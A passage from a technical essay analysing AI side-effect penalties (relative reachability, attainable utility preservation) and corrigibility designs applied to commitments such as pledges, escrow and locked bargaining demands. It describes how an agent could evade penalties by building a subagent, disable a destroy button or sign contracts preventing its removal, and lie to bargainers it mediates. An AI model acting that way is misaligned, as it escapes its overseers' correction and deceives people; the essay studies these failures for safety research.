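V(s) is the most task reward the agent could collect from state s. The states s_a and s_∅ follow action a and the no-op, respectively, and E is the average over random outcomes. Q(s, ∅) is the most task reward the agent could collect if it did nothing for one step and then pursued the task. The denominator is 0 when doing nothing is already best, and in that case the agent does nothing.

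The new denominator helps with delayed shutdown, where the original one-step penalty for disabling the switch is close to 0. Waiting one step also loses almost nothing, so the new formula divides one tiny number by another, and the penalty is close to λ. In the Correction gridworld, the earlier model-free agent disabled its switch at any λ up to 1, while the revised agent did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

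The formula also changes the penalty for commitments. Take the exclusivity pledge with a lapsing offer, where the agent can earn 16 points if it pledges and 10 if it waits. Ignoring discounting, and with all the reward still to come, the penalty for pledging is λ × (16 − 10)/(16 − 10), or λ. If the buyer's trust were worth only 1 extra point, the penalty would be λ × (11 − 10)/(11 − 10), again λ. So the penalty hardly deters a very profitable pledge but can prevent a marginal one. The agent also no longer has a reason to add the clause capping its output at 12 units, or to leave it out for its principals' sake, because the cap never affected its task reward.

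Turner recorded an objection from Armstrong that the revision doesn't resolve. The penalty still vanishes whenever the agent does nothing, so the agent only has to build its subagent without incurring a penalty along the way. Suppose building takes N turns and is close to the best plan for the task. The agent writes the following program:

- If the subagent is finished in N turns, it restrains the first agent for one turn and then pursues the task.
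- If it is finished in N + 1 turns, it pursues the task at once.

At each turn the agent can keep building the subagent or pause. If it keeps building, the subagent is ready on time but wastes a turn. If it pauses, the subagent is ready a turn later but doesn't waste one. The expected task reward is the same either way, so the penalty for building is 0. If building were exactly the best plan, pausing would be equally good, and Turner's rule for a zero denominator would stop the agent. But Armstrong only needs building to be nearly the best plan, and if some other action is slightly better, the denominator is positive and the loophole remains.

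Basing the penalty on the agent's own task therefore blocks subagents that permanently keep the agent's attainable reward low, but not one that wastes a single turn at the right moment. Turner accepted that the problem had survived all his other changes, and took this as weak evidence that it was harder than the other problems.

### Side effects that don't help the agent

Krakovna mainly objects that the revised penalty no longer prevents side effects, even in principle. Random auxiliary rewards work because they are likely to cover some of the outcomes people care about. The agent's own reward usually doesn't cover those outcomes, and if it did, designers wouldn't need a side-effect penalty.

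Her example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets one escape, the resulting pandemic could kill most life on Earth without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The revised formula would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, which do make it better at this task, but not for causing the pandemic.

She also expected the revised version to do badly in SafeLife, and Turner agreed. When he and his SafeLife co-authors later tried the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward, the agent caused about as many side effects as one with no penalty. Changes in its ability to do the task didn't correspond to damage to the green cells. Their learned auxiliary reward, by contrast, cut side effects to 28% of the no-penalty level in one of the easier tasks.

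Turner's defence was that he was concerned with a different danger, that of agents seeking power. He conjectured that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly by giving agents a reason to do so. A very capable agent might avoid breaking vases simply because people with power over it would object, so he set out to deal with power first. He also thought such an agent could defeat random auxiliary rewards by building something that held all of them constant. Krakovna doubted the conjecture, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war don't require anyone to take over the world.

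She and Rohin Shah also doubted that the revised penalty would usefully limit power. When the task and the penalty use the same reward, Krakovna expected the agent either to do nothing or to pursue the task without restraint, depending on λ. Turner compared his idea to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, buy another factory or make the staff work longer. Turner thought these were good questions and conceded that his equations didn't work as well as he would like, though he still believed the idea had some merit.

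The pledge raises the same difficulty. It makes the supplier better at its task because a buyer now trusts the supplier, and the formula treats this the same as a gain in power over other people. The formula also assigns no penalty to a pledge that takes away options the principals had but their agent doesn't need.

### Who answers for a created agent?

One reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* attributed the loophole to the penalty not distinguishing subagents from people. Under AUP, a robot could build and release a subagent slightly worse than itself at an auxiliary goal. The robot would still do best by pursuing the goal itself, so its attainable value wouldn't change. If designers dropped the comparison with doing nothing, the robot would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at that goal.

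The reader offered an analogy in which Alice and Bob's son, Carl, breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people have developed complicated rules for deciding. The reader suspected that an impact measure for complex environments would also need to be more complicated and to draw on particular facts about the world.

Turner disagreed on both counts. He said that simple measures already scaled to complex environments and called responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement". In his account, an event has an impact on a person if it changes how well they can get what they want, whoever caused it.

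The evidence for scaling doesn't settle the question, because the SafeLife tests counted damaged green cells and did not measure whether an agent would build another to act for it. Turner's other point is stronger for changes that actually happen. Under the inaction baseline, a measure that tracks quantities in the world counts a vase broken by a subagent the same way as one broken by the first robot. Designers don't have to decide who was responsible, because neither vase would have broken if the first robot had never acted.

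Abilities are harder to handle, because to penalize the first robot for the subagent's power, designers would have to say what the subagent could do if it tried. Armstrong doubts that this question always has an answer. Instead of building a second robot, the first could send a boulder rolling past the red button towards the blue one. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and Armstrong sees no principled difference between the laws of physics preventing that turn and programming preventing the subagent from making it.

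## An escrow deposit and a bargaining demand locked into a delegate

An AI agent can also hand its commitment to an escrow service, a bank, or a successor that it has programmed and can no longer instruct. Whether its principals should allow this is part of an older dispute about whether a corrigible AI can make binding agreements at all.

### Can a corrigible AI sign an agreement?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants AI systems that help him find and correct his mistakes in building them, keep him informed about what they do, and leave him in effective control of his resources. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that this could undermine the hope that AI systems will cooperate better than people do because they can be more transparent. If users can override every commitment their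 AI makes, another AI can't trust it any more than it trusts the user.

Dai made the same point about a short story in which an AI assistant tells its owner that it can sign an agreement only if it commits to honoring the agreement even against the owner's orders. He argued that an AI that started out corrigible would have to stop being corrigible to sign.

One commenter replied that they would be very nervous about making such an exception, and that people should think long and carefully before allowing any hard commitments. In the meantime, they suggested two methods that keep the AI corrigible. The AI could put resources in escrow, in a simple mechanism that nobody can correct and that releases them under fixed conditions. It could also make commitments that last only as long as a single indivisible action, such as a purchase. Another participant asked whether an AI limited to these methods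 could stay competitive, and that question remains open.

Another suggestion was to let people override the AI only if every human party to the agreement consents. The buyer in the exclusivity pledge wants the pledge kept, so it would refuse consent or charge for it, which makes the pledge credible. In Schelling's house sale, the seller wants the buyer's $16,000 limit lifted, so she would consent as soon as he wavered, and the limit would be worthless. The rule therefore supports promises that the counterparty welcomes and weakens demands and threats against it, which may be an advantage. But if an AI signs something disastrous for its principals and profitable for the counterparty, they can correct it only if the counterparty agrees.

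Christiano replied to Dai that making binding agreements and delegating to an AI are separate problems. If people can bind themselves by any means, someone who is already bound can hand the work to a corrigible AI. He accepted that an AI built to enforce a treaty between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them, and he found that somewhat scary. He often imagines such an AI answering to a judiciary. The judiciary could be slow and expensive because the AI would do the enforcing, but that leaves the question of how to set it up.

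Christiano's separation keeps the AI corrigible, but it gives up part of what Dai hoped for. The AI's transparency adds little if the agreement is only as strong as the courts that hold the user to it. The separation also means the side-effect penalty doesn't cover the commitment. The user signs the contract without any action by the agent, so the contract is part of both the inaction and the stepwise inaction baselines.

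Very short commitments also leave little to penalize. Both measures compare the states that follow an action, so they register what the agent bought but not the brief period when it was bound. Escrow lasts longer, so it leaves more to penalize.

### A deposit of one unit in ten

Suppose an agent holds 10 units of its principal's cash, which it can spend in whole units but can't replace. It can run the business in ten ways, for example by serving different customers, and can switch freely among them. A state is a cash balance from 0 to 10 combined with one way of running the business, so there are 110 states. To keep the list short, states don't include whether a promise is in force. This example and the others in this section are new calculations from the published definitions, not experimental results.

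The agent promises a counterparty that it will avoid some of the ten ways, and deposits 1 unit with an escrow service. If the agent breaks the promise, the service will pay the unit to the counterparty. Otherwise, it will return the unit to the principal after the agent's task ends.

After making the deposit, the agent can still run the business in any of the ten ways, because it can always break the promise and forfeit the unit. But it can no longer have 10 units in cash, so it loses the ten states with a full balance. The undiscounted relative reachability (RR) penalty is therefore 10/110, or about 0.09, no matter how many ways the promise forbids. If the agent instead made the forbidden ways impossible, it would lose 11 states for each one.

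This happens because discounted reachability counts how long the agent needs to reach a state but not how much reward it loses on the way, an omission Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a state that is only one step away, but taking that step would incur a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for such losses but don't work one out. A simple version would multiply a state's reachability by 0.9 for each unit the agent has to forfeit to get there.

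| Ways of running the business that the promise forbids | RR penalty if they become impossible | RR penalty for the deposit | RR penalty for the deposit, with forfeits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The extra term makes the penalty rise with the scope of the promise, but only slowly, because 1 unit is a small loss to the agent.

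The published RR penalty rises by 1/11 with each further unit of deposit. A counterparty who thinks the agent could gain 3 units by breaking the promise will ask for a deposit of 4, which makes the penalty 0.36. The penalty therefore depends on how much the counterparty expects the agent to gain by breaking the promise. A promise that covers nearly everything the business does has a low penalty if the agent has little reason to break it.

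The penalty also depends on how the payment is arranged. If the escrow service returns the deposit after 12 steps, while the agent is still working, the agent can eventually reach every state again and the undiscounted penalty is 0. With the reachability discount of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.01. If a bank guarantees the payment instead, the agent hands over no cash when it signs. It loses only the states that combine forbidden conduct with a full balance, so the penalty is at most 9/110, or about 0.08. If the bank would recover the money from an account outside the agent's model, the penalty is 0, even if the sum would ruin the principal.

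A low score for a small deposit is defensible because the principal can still correct the agent at a known cost of 1 unit. But relative reachability would also give a low score to a promise with a ruinous forfeit if the agent's model left out the forfeit.

### What an agent that wanted only cash would do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can account for money directly if designers make it an auxiliary reward. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 per step for each unit of cash the agent holds. The agent can hold 10 units at each step without the deposit and 9 with it, so the scaled penalty is 0.1. If the deposit comes back after 12 steps, the penalty at the default discount factor of 0.996 is less than 0.005.

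The penalty stays small because an agent that wanted only cash would keep the promise and get its deposit back, so the calculation does not include the forfeit that makes the promise credible.

An auxiliary reward for one of the forbidden ways of running the business doesn't add to the penalty, because the agent could give up the deposit and pursue that reward as well as before, so its attainable value doesn't change. A reward for profit does add to the penalty if forbidden conduct would be more profitable than anything the promise allows. The promise then lowers the most profit the agent could make, but by no more than the deposit.

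When an agent backs a commitment with money it could afford to lose, the amount at stake limits the side-effect penalty under both measures. Neither measure includes what the counterparty does in response. The scores would be the same if the deposit backed a threat to ruin the counterparty unless it paid.

### Two successors that each demand 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a more dangerous commitment in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns about the other's. The two demands would then add up to 120% of the resource.

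To score such a demand, suppose the two sides can divide the resource in steps of ten percentage points, so the agent's side can get any of eleven shares from 0% to 100%. Two more possible states, conflict and no outcome yet, bring the total to 13. Either side can start a conflict at any time. The locked successor refuses any share below 60% but can accept 60% or more. For now, suppose the agent models the other side as willing to accept any division.

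If only the successor can settle, the six shares from 0% to 50% are unreachable, and the undiscounted RR penalty is 6/13, or 0.46. If the principal can still concede by telling the agent to bypass the successor and sign a deal, every share remains reachable and the penalty is 0.

Here RR does respond to what makes a commitment binding, because if the principal were able to concede, the other side could wait for that. But the result depends on the agent being able to carry out the concession. If the principal could concede only by dealing with the other side without the agent, the penalty would be 0.46 again unless the agent's model included that possibility.

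RR responds much less to the size of the demand. Locking in a demand for 50% has a penalty of 5/13, or 0.38, and each additional ten percentage points adds 1/13. Two demands for 50% are compatible and two for 60% lead to conflict, but the formula doesn't account for that conflict because it depends only on how many shares the agent has ruled out for itself.

### When the other side responds

Whether a locked demand causes conflict depends on how the other side responds, so we next add that response to the agent's model. For AUP, suppose the only auxiliary reward is the share the agent's side receives, and conflict destroys the resource. The agent can lock its successor only before talks begin, so it loses the chance if it waits.

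| How the other side behaves in the agent's model | Best share after waiting | Best share after locking | AUP, decrease-only | AUP, absolute | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any division | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Insists on half, but gives in to a locked demand for 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Has already locked in 60% for itself | 40% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

AUP's penalty reflects the losses from conflict only when the model includes the other side's locked demand. If the model assumes that the other side will accept anything, AUP assigns no penalty to locking in a demand. The pattern is similar with many random auxiliary rewards, each of which assigns one number to each of the 13 states. The penalty is then 0.06 if the other side accepts anything and 0.24 if it has locked in its own demand.

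The RR penalty moves in the wrong direction, since it is lowest when locking makes a conflict certain. In that case, the other side's demand has already put the 50% share out of reach, so the agent has one fewer state to lose. RR treats conflict like any other state and scores reaching it as no worse than reaching a deal.

Because verification is delayed, the agent won't know which case it is in. Suppose it believes there is a one-in-five chance that the other side has already locked in 60%, and that otherwise the other side will give in. If the agent waits, its best expected share is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 50, or 48%. If it locks its successor, its expected share is 0.8 × 60, also 48%. Attainable value doesn't change, so the AUP penalty is 0, even though locking has a 20% chance of destroying everything the two sides are bargaining over. If the chance is one in ten instead, locking raises the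 expected share from 49% to 54%, and a penalty that counts only decreases is still 0.

This cancellation happens because a single auxiliary reward combines the gain from winning with the loss from fighting. Designers could add a reward for something that only a conflict would harm, such as traffic through a nearby port. If a conflict would close the port, a one-in-five chance of conflict lowers that reward's attainable value by a fifth, and no gain elsewhere offsets it. But this works only if the designers think of the port and the agent's model predicts the conflict.

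### Do the scores follow the danger?

The exclusivity pledge had an undiscounted RR penalty of 3/5, which can be compared with the new scores even though they come from different lists of states. If one agent faced all three decisions in a single world, and none affected the others, each commitment would remove the same fraction of the combined states as it does of its own list. The table assumes that the other side in the bargaining case will accept any division.

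| Commitment | RR penalty | What the principal can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked 60% demand, principal can concede | 0 | settle at any share |
| Deposit of 1 unit, nine of ten ways forbidden | 0.09 | pay 1 unit and change course |
| Locked 60% demand, principal cannot concede | 0.46 | hold out for 60% or more, or fight |
| Exclusivity pledge | 0.60 | supply the buyer or stop |

This ranking reasonably reflects how much control the principals keep. They lose nothing in the lowest-scoring commitment, lose a little in the next, and can't undo the two highest-scoring ones.

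It is much worse as a ranking of danger, because it ranks the pledge above the demand, even though the pledge can at worst lose a customer and the demand can start a conflict. The order depends partly on how finely the designers divide the resource. With steps of one percentage point instead of ten, the penalty for the demand rises to 60/103, or 0.58, almost the same as for the pledge.

The ranking affects the agent's choices. Suppose that each percentage point of the resource is worth 1 point of task reward, and that the agent expects the other side to give in, so that locking its successor gains 10 points. With RR, the agent refuses to lock in the demand only if the penalty weight β is above about 22, but it refuses the pledge, which gains 6 points, once β is above 10. At weights between 10 and 22, it turns down a deal that helps both sides and makes a demand that may lead to a fight. If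 a percentage point were worth less than about 0.46 points of reward, the agent would give up the demand first, but the formula doesn't ensure that a dangerous commitment is less profitable than a useful one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is itself worried about hasty commitments, and plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible ones without considering safer alternatives. A defender of the penalties could argue that a penalty on lost options would at least make an agent hesitate. This is the best argument for applying RR to bargaining, and it seems right as far as it goes.

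The Center also warns that trying to prevent bad commitments could delay good ones. It wants AIs to be able to use *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In one version, each side keeps its original demand but agrees that, if talks fail, both will honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In another, an agent gives its successor a *surrogate goal*, something new to care about that a threatener can target without harming what the agent originally valued. Surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, so a penalty that led agents to delay every commitment could do harm.

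Making a demand safer in this way does not lower its RR penalty. A successor that demands 60% but would accept a simulated war still rules out the same six shares, so its penalty is still 0.46. The simulated war adds an outcome, but RR doesn't count gains. AUP can reflect the improvement, since with evenly matched sides each would expect about half of the resource instead of nothing. But AUP again needs a model in which the other side has locked in its demand and has accepted the same arrangement.

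### Commitments that a third party vouches for

An existing third party can make a commitment credible without taking a deposit or removing any options. Leskelä discusses an arbitrator, an AI system far more capable than the agents it serves. It would examine the agents and report whether they mean to keep their word, but would not punish anyone. Several agents could build it together, so that each could be fairly confident that none of the others had biased it.

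She also sketches an arrangement that needs fewer resources, based on networks of trust. Agent A trusts agent B because they share many internal parts, and B trusts agent C because of their shared history. A and C can't judge each other directly, but they can verify an agreement through B.

Suppose an arbitrator confirms that an agent will never supply a buyer's rival. The agent can still reach every state it could before, including the one where it supplies the rival. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation assign no penalty, except perhaps for the arbitrator's fee. The buyer relies on the confirmation and invests, as it would have after the exclusivity pledge. If the arbitrator instead confirmed that the agent would carry out a threat, the direct penalty would still be 0.

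If the agent's intentions are fixed, the examination only reveals an intention it already had and binds nothing. But if the agent rewrites itself so that it will pass, it has committed itself. Whether either measure registers this commitment depends on whether the calculation assumes the agent could still act differently.

### What a better model would have to predict

One could object that these faults arise only because the examples are small, and that with longer inaction rollouts and a better world model, the penalty would include what third parties and counterparties do later.

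Longer rollouts help in one of the cases. Suppose the principal can still concede in person, but a conflict will start after 100 steps if nobody acts, because the other side has also locked in 60%. A comparison on the day of locking gives an RR penalty of 0. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, whereas Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and give later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weighted comparison gives the conflict a penalty of 0.17 if talks would have stayed open without the lock. The penalty would be 0.46 if the conflict started immediately.

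Longer rollouts don't help with promises to refrain from something. The agent does nothing during a rollout, so it never breaks such a promise by supplying the rival or running the business in a forbidden way. An escrow service or guarantor that acts only after a breach therefore never acts, however long the rollout. The penalty can reflect the third party's response only through the agent's attainable values, and calculating those requires a model of what would happen if the agent broke its word.

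Such a model is feasible for an escrow service with fixed rules, because it only has to predict that the service will pay out when its conditions are met. Bargaining requires much more of the model, which has to predict when the other side will learn of the agent's commitment, whether the other side will have made its own by then, and whether it will keep its own after learning of the agent's. The penalty requires the same predictions for the baseline, in which the agent did not commit. Only one of the two cases will happen, so the agent can't check its predictions for the other against experience.

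The other AI also makes predictions about the agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers whether each AI could demand 60% but drop the demand once it verifies that the other has made an incompatible one. This might not prevent the conflict, because each AI may expect the other to demand more if it can see that the first would back down, and so may keep its own demand unconditional. The Center adds that an agent may try to influence others by announcing its commitment first, and that advanced AIs might respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs and reasoning behind it. To predict the other AI's response, the agent's model would have to include that AI's model of the agent.

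The published experiments avoided this difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of each gridworld to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, and left other ways of computing the baseline to future work. The conveyor belts in their gridworlds also move the same way whatever the agent is expected to do.

Leskelä gives a reason to doubt that agents will have such models of each other. Her arbitrator is meant to solve the problem of predicting whether another AI will stick to a demand, and she thinks even a much more capable system might fail at this. She notes that people have far more neurons than the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302, but still mostly don't understand how its nervous system works. Two AIs of similar ability would lack that advantage, so they would probably have to judge each other by their histories and small inconsistencies in behaviour.

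If an agent had an accurate model, it would often need the penalty less. An agent whose task is to obtain a large share of the resource would predict that locking its successor leads to conflict and no share, so its task reward alone would lead it to refuse. The penalty would still matter for damage that the task reward omits, such as the closed port, but in bargaining it can prevent such damage only after someone has solved the harder problem of predicting the other side.

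## Two designs that protect the principals' options directly

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both measure what the agent can still reach or achieve. But the agent's principals are the people who may need to undo a commitment, and their options can differ from the agent's. Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticize both measures for this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Turner's revised penalty changed which gains count, but it still measured the agent's own ability.

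Two recent designs try to protect what people can do. Neither was written for business negotiations, so the scores for contracts and pledges in this section are new calculations from the published definitions, not experimental results.

### Who can cancel the pledge?

The exclusivity pledge removed three of the supplier's five states because nobody could undo it. Suppose instead that the contract may let someone cancel the pledge.

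| Who can cancel | Undiscounted RR penalty | What the principals lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0 | their own way out; they depend on the agent to cancel |
| Principals only | 3/5, or 0 if they always cancel when the agent asks | nothing |
| Both | 0 | nothing |
| Neither | 3/5 | all three unpledged states |

RR gives sensible scores when both or neither can cancel. It goes wrong in the other two rows.

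If only the agent can cancel, perhaps because the contract accepts only the agent's digital key, RR assigns no penalty. The principals can still get out of the pledge as long as the agent obeys them, but the pledge becomes permanent if they switch the agent off.

If only the principals can cancel a contract, they have lost nothing by it, yet the agent may incur the full penalty. The penalty depends on how the agent expects them to respond if it asks them to cancel. If it can ask only once and expects a 50% chance that they agree, the penalty is 3/10. The penalty therefore falls as the principals become easier to persuade, but that shouldn't lead an agent to sign more contracts.

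The buyer can rely fully on the pledge only if neither side can cancel it, but that version in the table takes the most options from the principals.

### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes access to the off switch one of the agent's own objectives. The basic setting is a one-round game in which an assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant can send messages. It then acts immediately (which disables its off switch), waits for approval, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

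The assistant has five objectives, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. **Deference:** it scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down.
2. **Switch access:** it loses points for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** it scores +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** it loses points for the average change in a set of auxiliary rewards, each between 0 and 1.
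5. **Task reward:** it earns the ordinary reward for its task, which must lie between −B and B.

The fourth objective is a version of AUP for an assistant that can't see the whole state. The assistant averages each auxiliary reward over the states it considers likely after its action. In Nayebi's 2026 version, it compares this average with the one it would expect after doing nothing for one step. The 2025 version used the assistant's current beliefs as the baseline, so, like the starting-state baseline, it could penalize changes that were going to happen anyway.

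The original AUP measures how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could collect in future. Nayebi's version uses only the reward in the next state, so it protects an option only if one of the auxiliary rewards describes that option. One of his examples is a reward for the off switch, equal to the highest probability that the agent could end up switched off within a few steps if it did nothing itself. This reward measures what people can do without the agent's help.

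A similar reward would work for contracts. Its value would be the highest probability that the principals could be free of the pledge within a few steps while the agent did nothing. This value is 1 before the agent signs. Afterwards it stays at 1 if the principals can cancel, and drops to 0 if only the agent can or nobody can. Unlike RR, this reward falls in exactly the two rows where the principals can't cancel the pledge themselves.

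Nayebi adds the five objectives together with weights α₁ to α₅. An agent that maximizes one ordinary reward, he proves, can't meet all the standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment where it can tamper with that reward and where some catastrophes earn points. His answer is to make the gaps between the weights so large that the task can never outweigh the other four objectives. The condition that matters most for commitments is

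α₄ > (2B / |c|) × α₅

where |c| is in effect the smallest AUP penalty that has to deter the agent. If all the conditions on the weights hold, his first theorem says that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch as it would have been, tells the truth and keeps the AUP penalty at 0. Only then does it pursue the task.

### No task reward is large enough

A commitment could violate any of the first four objectives. An agent that signs without approval violates deference. A service contract that disables the off switch violates switch access, although a contract that makes the principals pay for using the switch might not. Truthfulness rules out bluffing, so Schelling's house buyer could not claim a $16,000 limit he had never set.

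An honest, approved pledge that doesn't interfere with the off switch can still violate the fourth objective. Nayebi calculates the AUP penalty from what the assistant expects after it has seen the human's reply, and he makes no exception for actions the human has approved.

Suppose there are ten auxiliary rewards and the pledge changes one of them from 1 to 0, for a penalty of 0.1. Let B be 16 points, and let 0.1 be the smallest penalty that has to deter the agent. If α₅ is 1, α₄ must be more than 320. Weights of 499, 323, 322, 321 and 1 meet all of Nayebi's conditions. With these weights, the agent loses 32.1 points by making the pledge and earns 6 more than it would from an ordinary deal.

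No other task reward could justify the pledge either, because the largest possible improvement, from −16 to 16, is 32 points, which is still less than the penalty. An agent that can choose what to propose will therefore propose the ordinary deal, even if its principals would approve the pledge. With the original AUP, designers could lower λ until the agent signed, but lowering α₄ that far here would break the theorem's conditions.

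Nayebi offers a way to relax the rule by ignoring AUP penalties up to some tolerance τ. A tolerance of 0.1 would allow the pledge, but it would also allow any other action that changes one in ten auxiliary rewards, which might include permanent damage to the warehouse. Like the penalty weight in earlier examples, τ applies to the size of a change, regardless of whether the principals want it.

### Many rounds, and agents that create agents

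Negotiations usually take more than one round. Nayebi's third theorem covers games with many rounds and allows for errors in what the agent has learned and how well it plans. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an AUP penalty. If there are no errors, the bound is 0.

The theorem, however, requires the safety margin of each objective to exceed 2M × γ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total reward possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. The margin for the AUP objective is always less than α₄, while the required gaps between the weights make M more than 4.5 times α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means the agent must value a reward one round away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996. With the weights from the pledge example, γ would have to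 be below about 0.000034. Larger gaps between the weights could raise this limit to at most about 0.011.

The bound also grows more than tenfold with each extra round, so small errors soon make it useless. An agent with these objectives might still behave well when it plans a supply contract months ahead, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

For agents that create other agents, the theorem assumes that creating an agent is a special action and that the new agent automatically receives the same five objectives. This assumption rules out Armstrong's subagent, which acts without restriction once the first robot has built it. It also rules out a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource, because the successor would have to wait for approval. Its principals could then tell it to accept less, and the other side could hold out until they did.

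An escrow mechanism with fixed rules is not an agent and wouldn't inherit any objectives, and neither would the boulder that Armstrong imagined rolling towards the button. The first agent's AUP penalty would have to prevent harmful uses of both. Because that penalty covers only one step ahead, it also wouldn't penalize a contract that becomes binding after thirty days, unless one of the auxiliary rewards extended that far into the future.

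Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He gives this as a reason to build inheritance in instead of inspecting each new agent.

### Counting what people can achieve

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaces the penalty with the aim of increasing people's power, defined as their ability to achieve many different goals. The robot has no task of its own.

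A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. V is the probability that the person succeeds, given how someone with that goal would behave and what the robot will do. With the exponent they used in their experiment, a person's power is

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of V²

Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring V makes reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that can each be reached with probability 1/2, gives log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person has.

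RR assumes the agent will find the best route to every state. This measure instead uses a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes, so an option someone doesn't know about or can't use adds little to their power.

The robot combines the power of several people by adding up 1/X for each person, where X is 2 raised to that person's power. X is roughly the number of goals the person can achieve. The robot tries to keep the sum small, and since 1/X is largest for people with few options, it protects them most. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1. Taking an option from one of them raises the sum above 1, however many options the other person gains.

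This protection weakens as more people benefit. When three people have two options each, the robot would take an option from one of them if this left each of the others with more than four. The 2026 version lets designers strengthen the protection. At one setting, even unlimited gains for seven other people wouldn't justify taking someone's last choice.

### A robot that gains by binding itself

The power measure includes how people respond, so it can reward an agent for having fewer options, which RR never does. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people expect the worst of any action it hasn't ruled out.

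In their main example, the robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of the two. The person has two buttons to press. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can do A at once. The person can then achieve only one goal, which is worth 0 bits.
- It can leave the buttons unlabelled and respond to them according to a secret plan. The person has to guess, which is worth log₂(2 × 1/4), or −1 bit.
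- It can commit to doing A for the first button and B for the second. This is worth 1 bit if the person always presses the right button, and 0.70 bits if they do so 90% of the time.

The robot makes the commitment if it expects the person to press the right button more than about 71% of the time. As in Schelling's game, reducing one side's options changes how the other side acts, and here the measure credits the robot with the result.

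Heitzig and Potham also prove, more generally, that with a single, fully rational person, the robot can do no better than to commit to its best plan at the start. But the robot would have followed that plan anyway, and the benefit comes from letting the person rely on it. In Schelling's game, by contrast, Row gains by committing to a move it would not otherwise make. Also, if a robot binds itself to a complete plan at the start, its principals can make only the corrections that the plan already allows.

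Some of their other examples are less reassuring. The robot will usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. By the same reasoning, it might sign a service contract that stops its principals from getting rid of it.

The robot may also deceive people. In one example, two people can each hold out or give way. If the robot convinces each that the other will hold out, both give way, and each achieves their goal with probability 3/4. If their beliefs were correct, one would succeed for certain and the other with probability only 1/3. The measure scores the more equal result higher, so a robot mediating between two bargainers might falsely tell each that the other had already locked in a demand. Nayebi's truthfulness objective forbids such lies. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a term that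 penalizes differences between what people believe about each other's actions and what they actually do.

They have tested the approach in a small gridworld where the robot had no commitments to make. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

### Giving up some options to gain others

The exclusivity pledge with a lapsing offer gives up the rival's business in return for larger orders. Suppose that the principals count as one person, who can have whatever they choose, and that each goal is to ship a particular number of units per step to a particular customer.

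If the agent waits, the principals can ship 0 to 10 units to the buyer or 1 to 10 units to the rival, which is 21 goals, or 4.39 bits. If the agent pledges, they can ship 0 to 16 units to the buyer, which is 17 goals, or 4.09 bits. The agent therefore refuses the pledge.

Now suppose the goals record whether the rival receives any units, but not how many. Waiting then leaves 12 goals, or 3.58 bits, while the pledge still leaves 17 goals, so the robot makes the pledge.

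The measure thus weighs gains against losses, which neither original measure does. But its result still depends on how finely designers divide up the possibilities, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge can distort it. They suggest treating every state as a goal, but designers then face the same problem when they choose the states.

The measure also covers everyone, including people on the other side of the deal. Take the version with 12 and 17 goals, and suppose the pledge raises the buyer's options from 4 to 8 but leaves the rival with one supplier instead of two. The sum of 1/X rises from 0.83 to 1.18, so the robot refuses. No gain for the principals or the buyer could change this, because the rival's term alone is now 1, which is more than the original 0.83. In a larger model, the rival would have many other options, and losing one supplier would matter less. Still, a company may not want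 its negotiating agent to protect its competitors.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would suit such a company better, in which the robot works for its current principal but avoids any action that would reduce overall human power in the long run. The rival's options would then limit the robot's actions but would not be part of its goal.

### Weighted options and approved commitments

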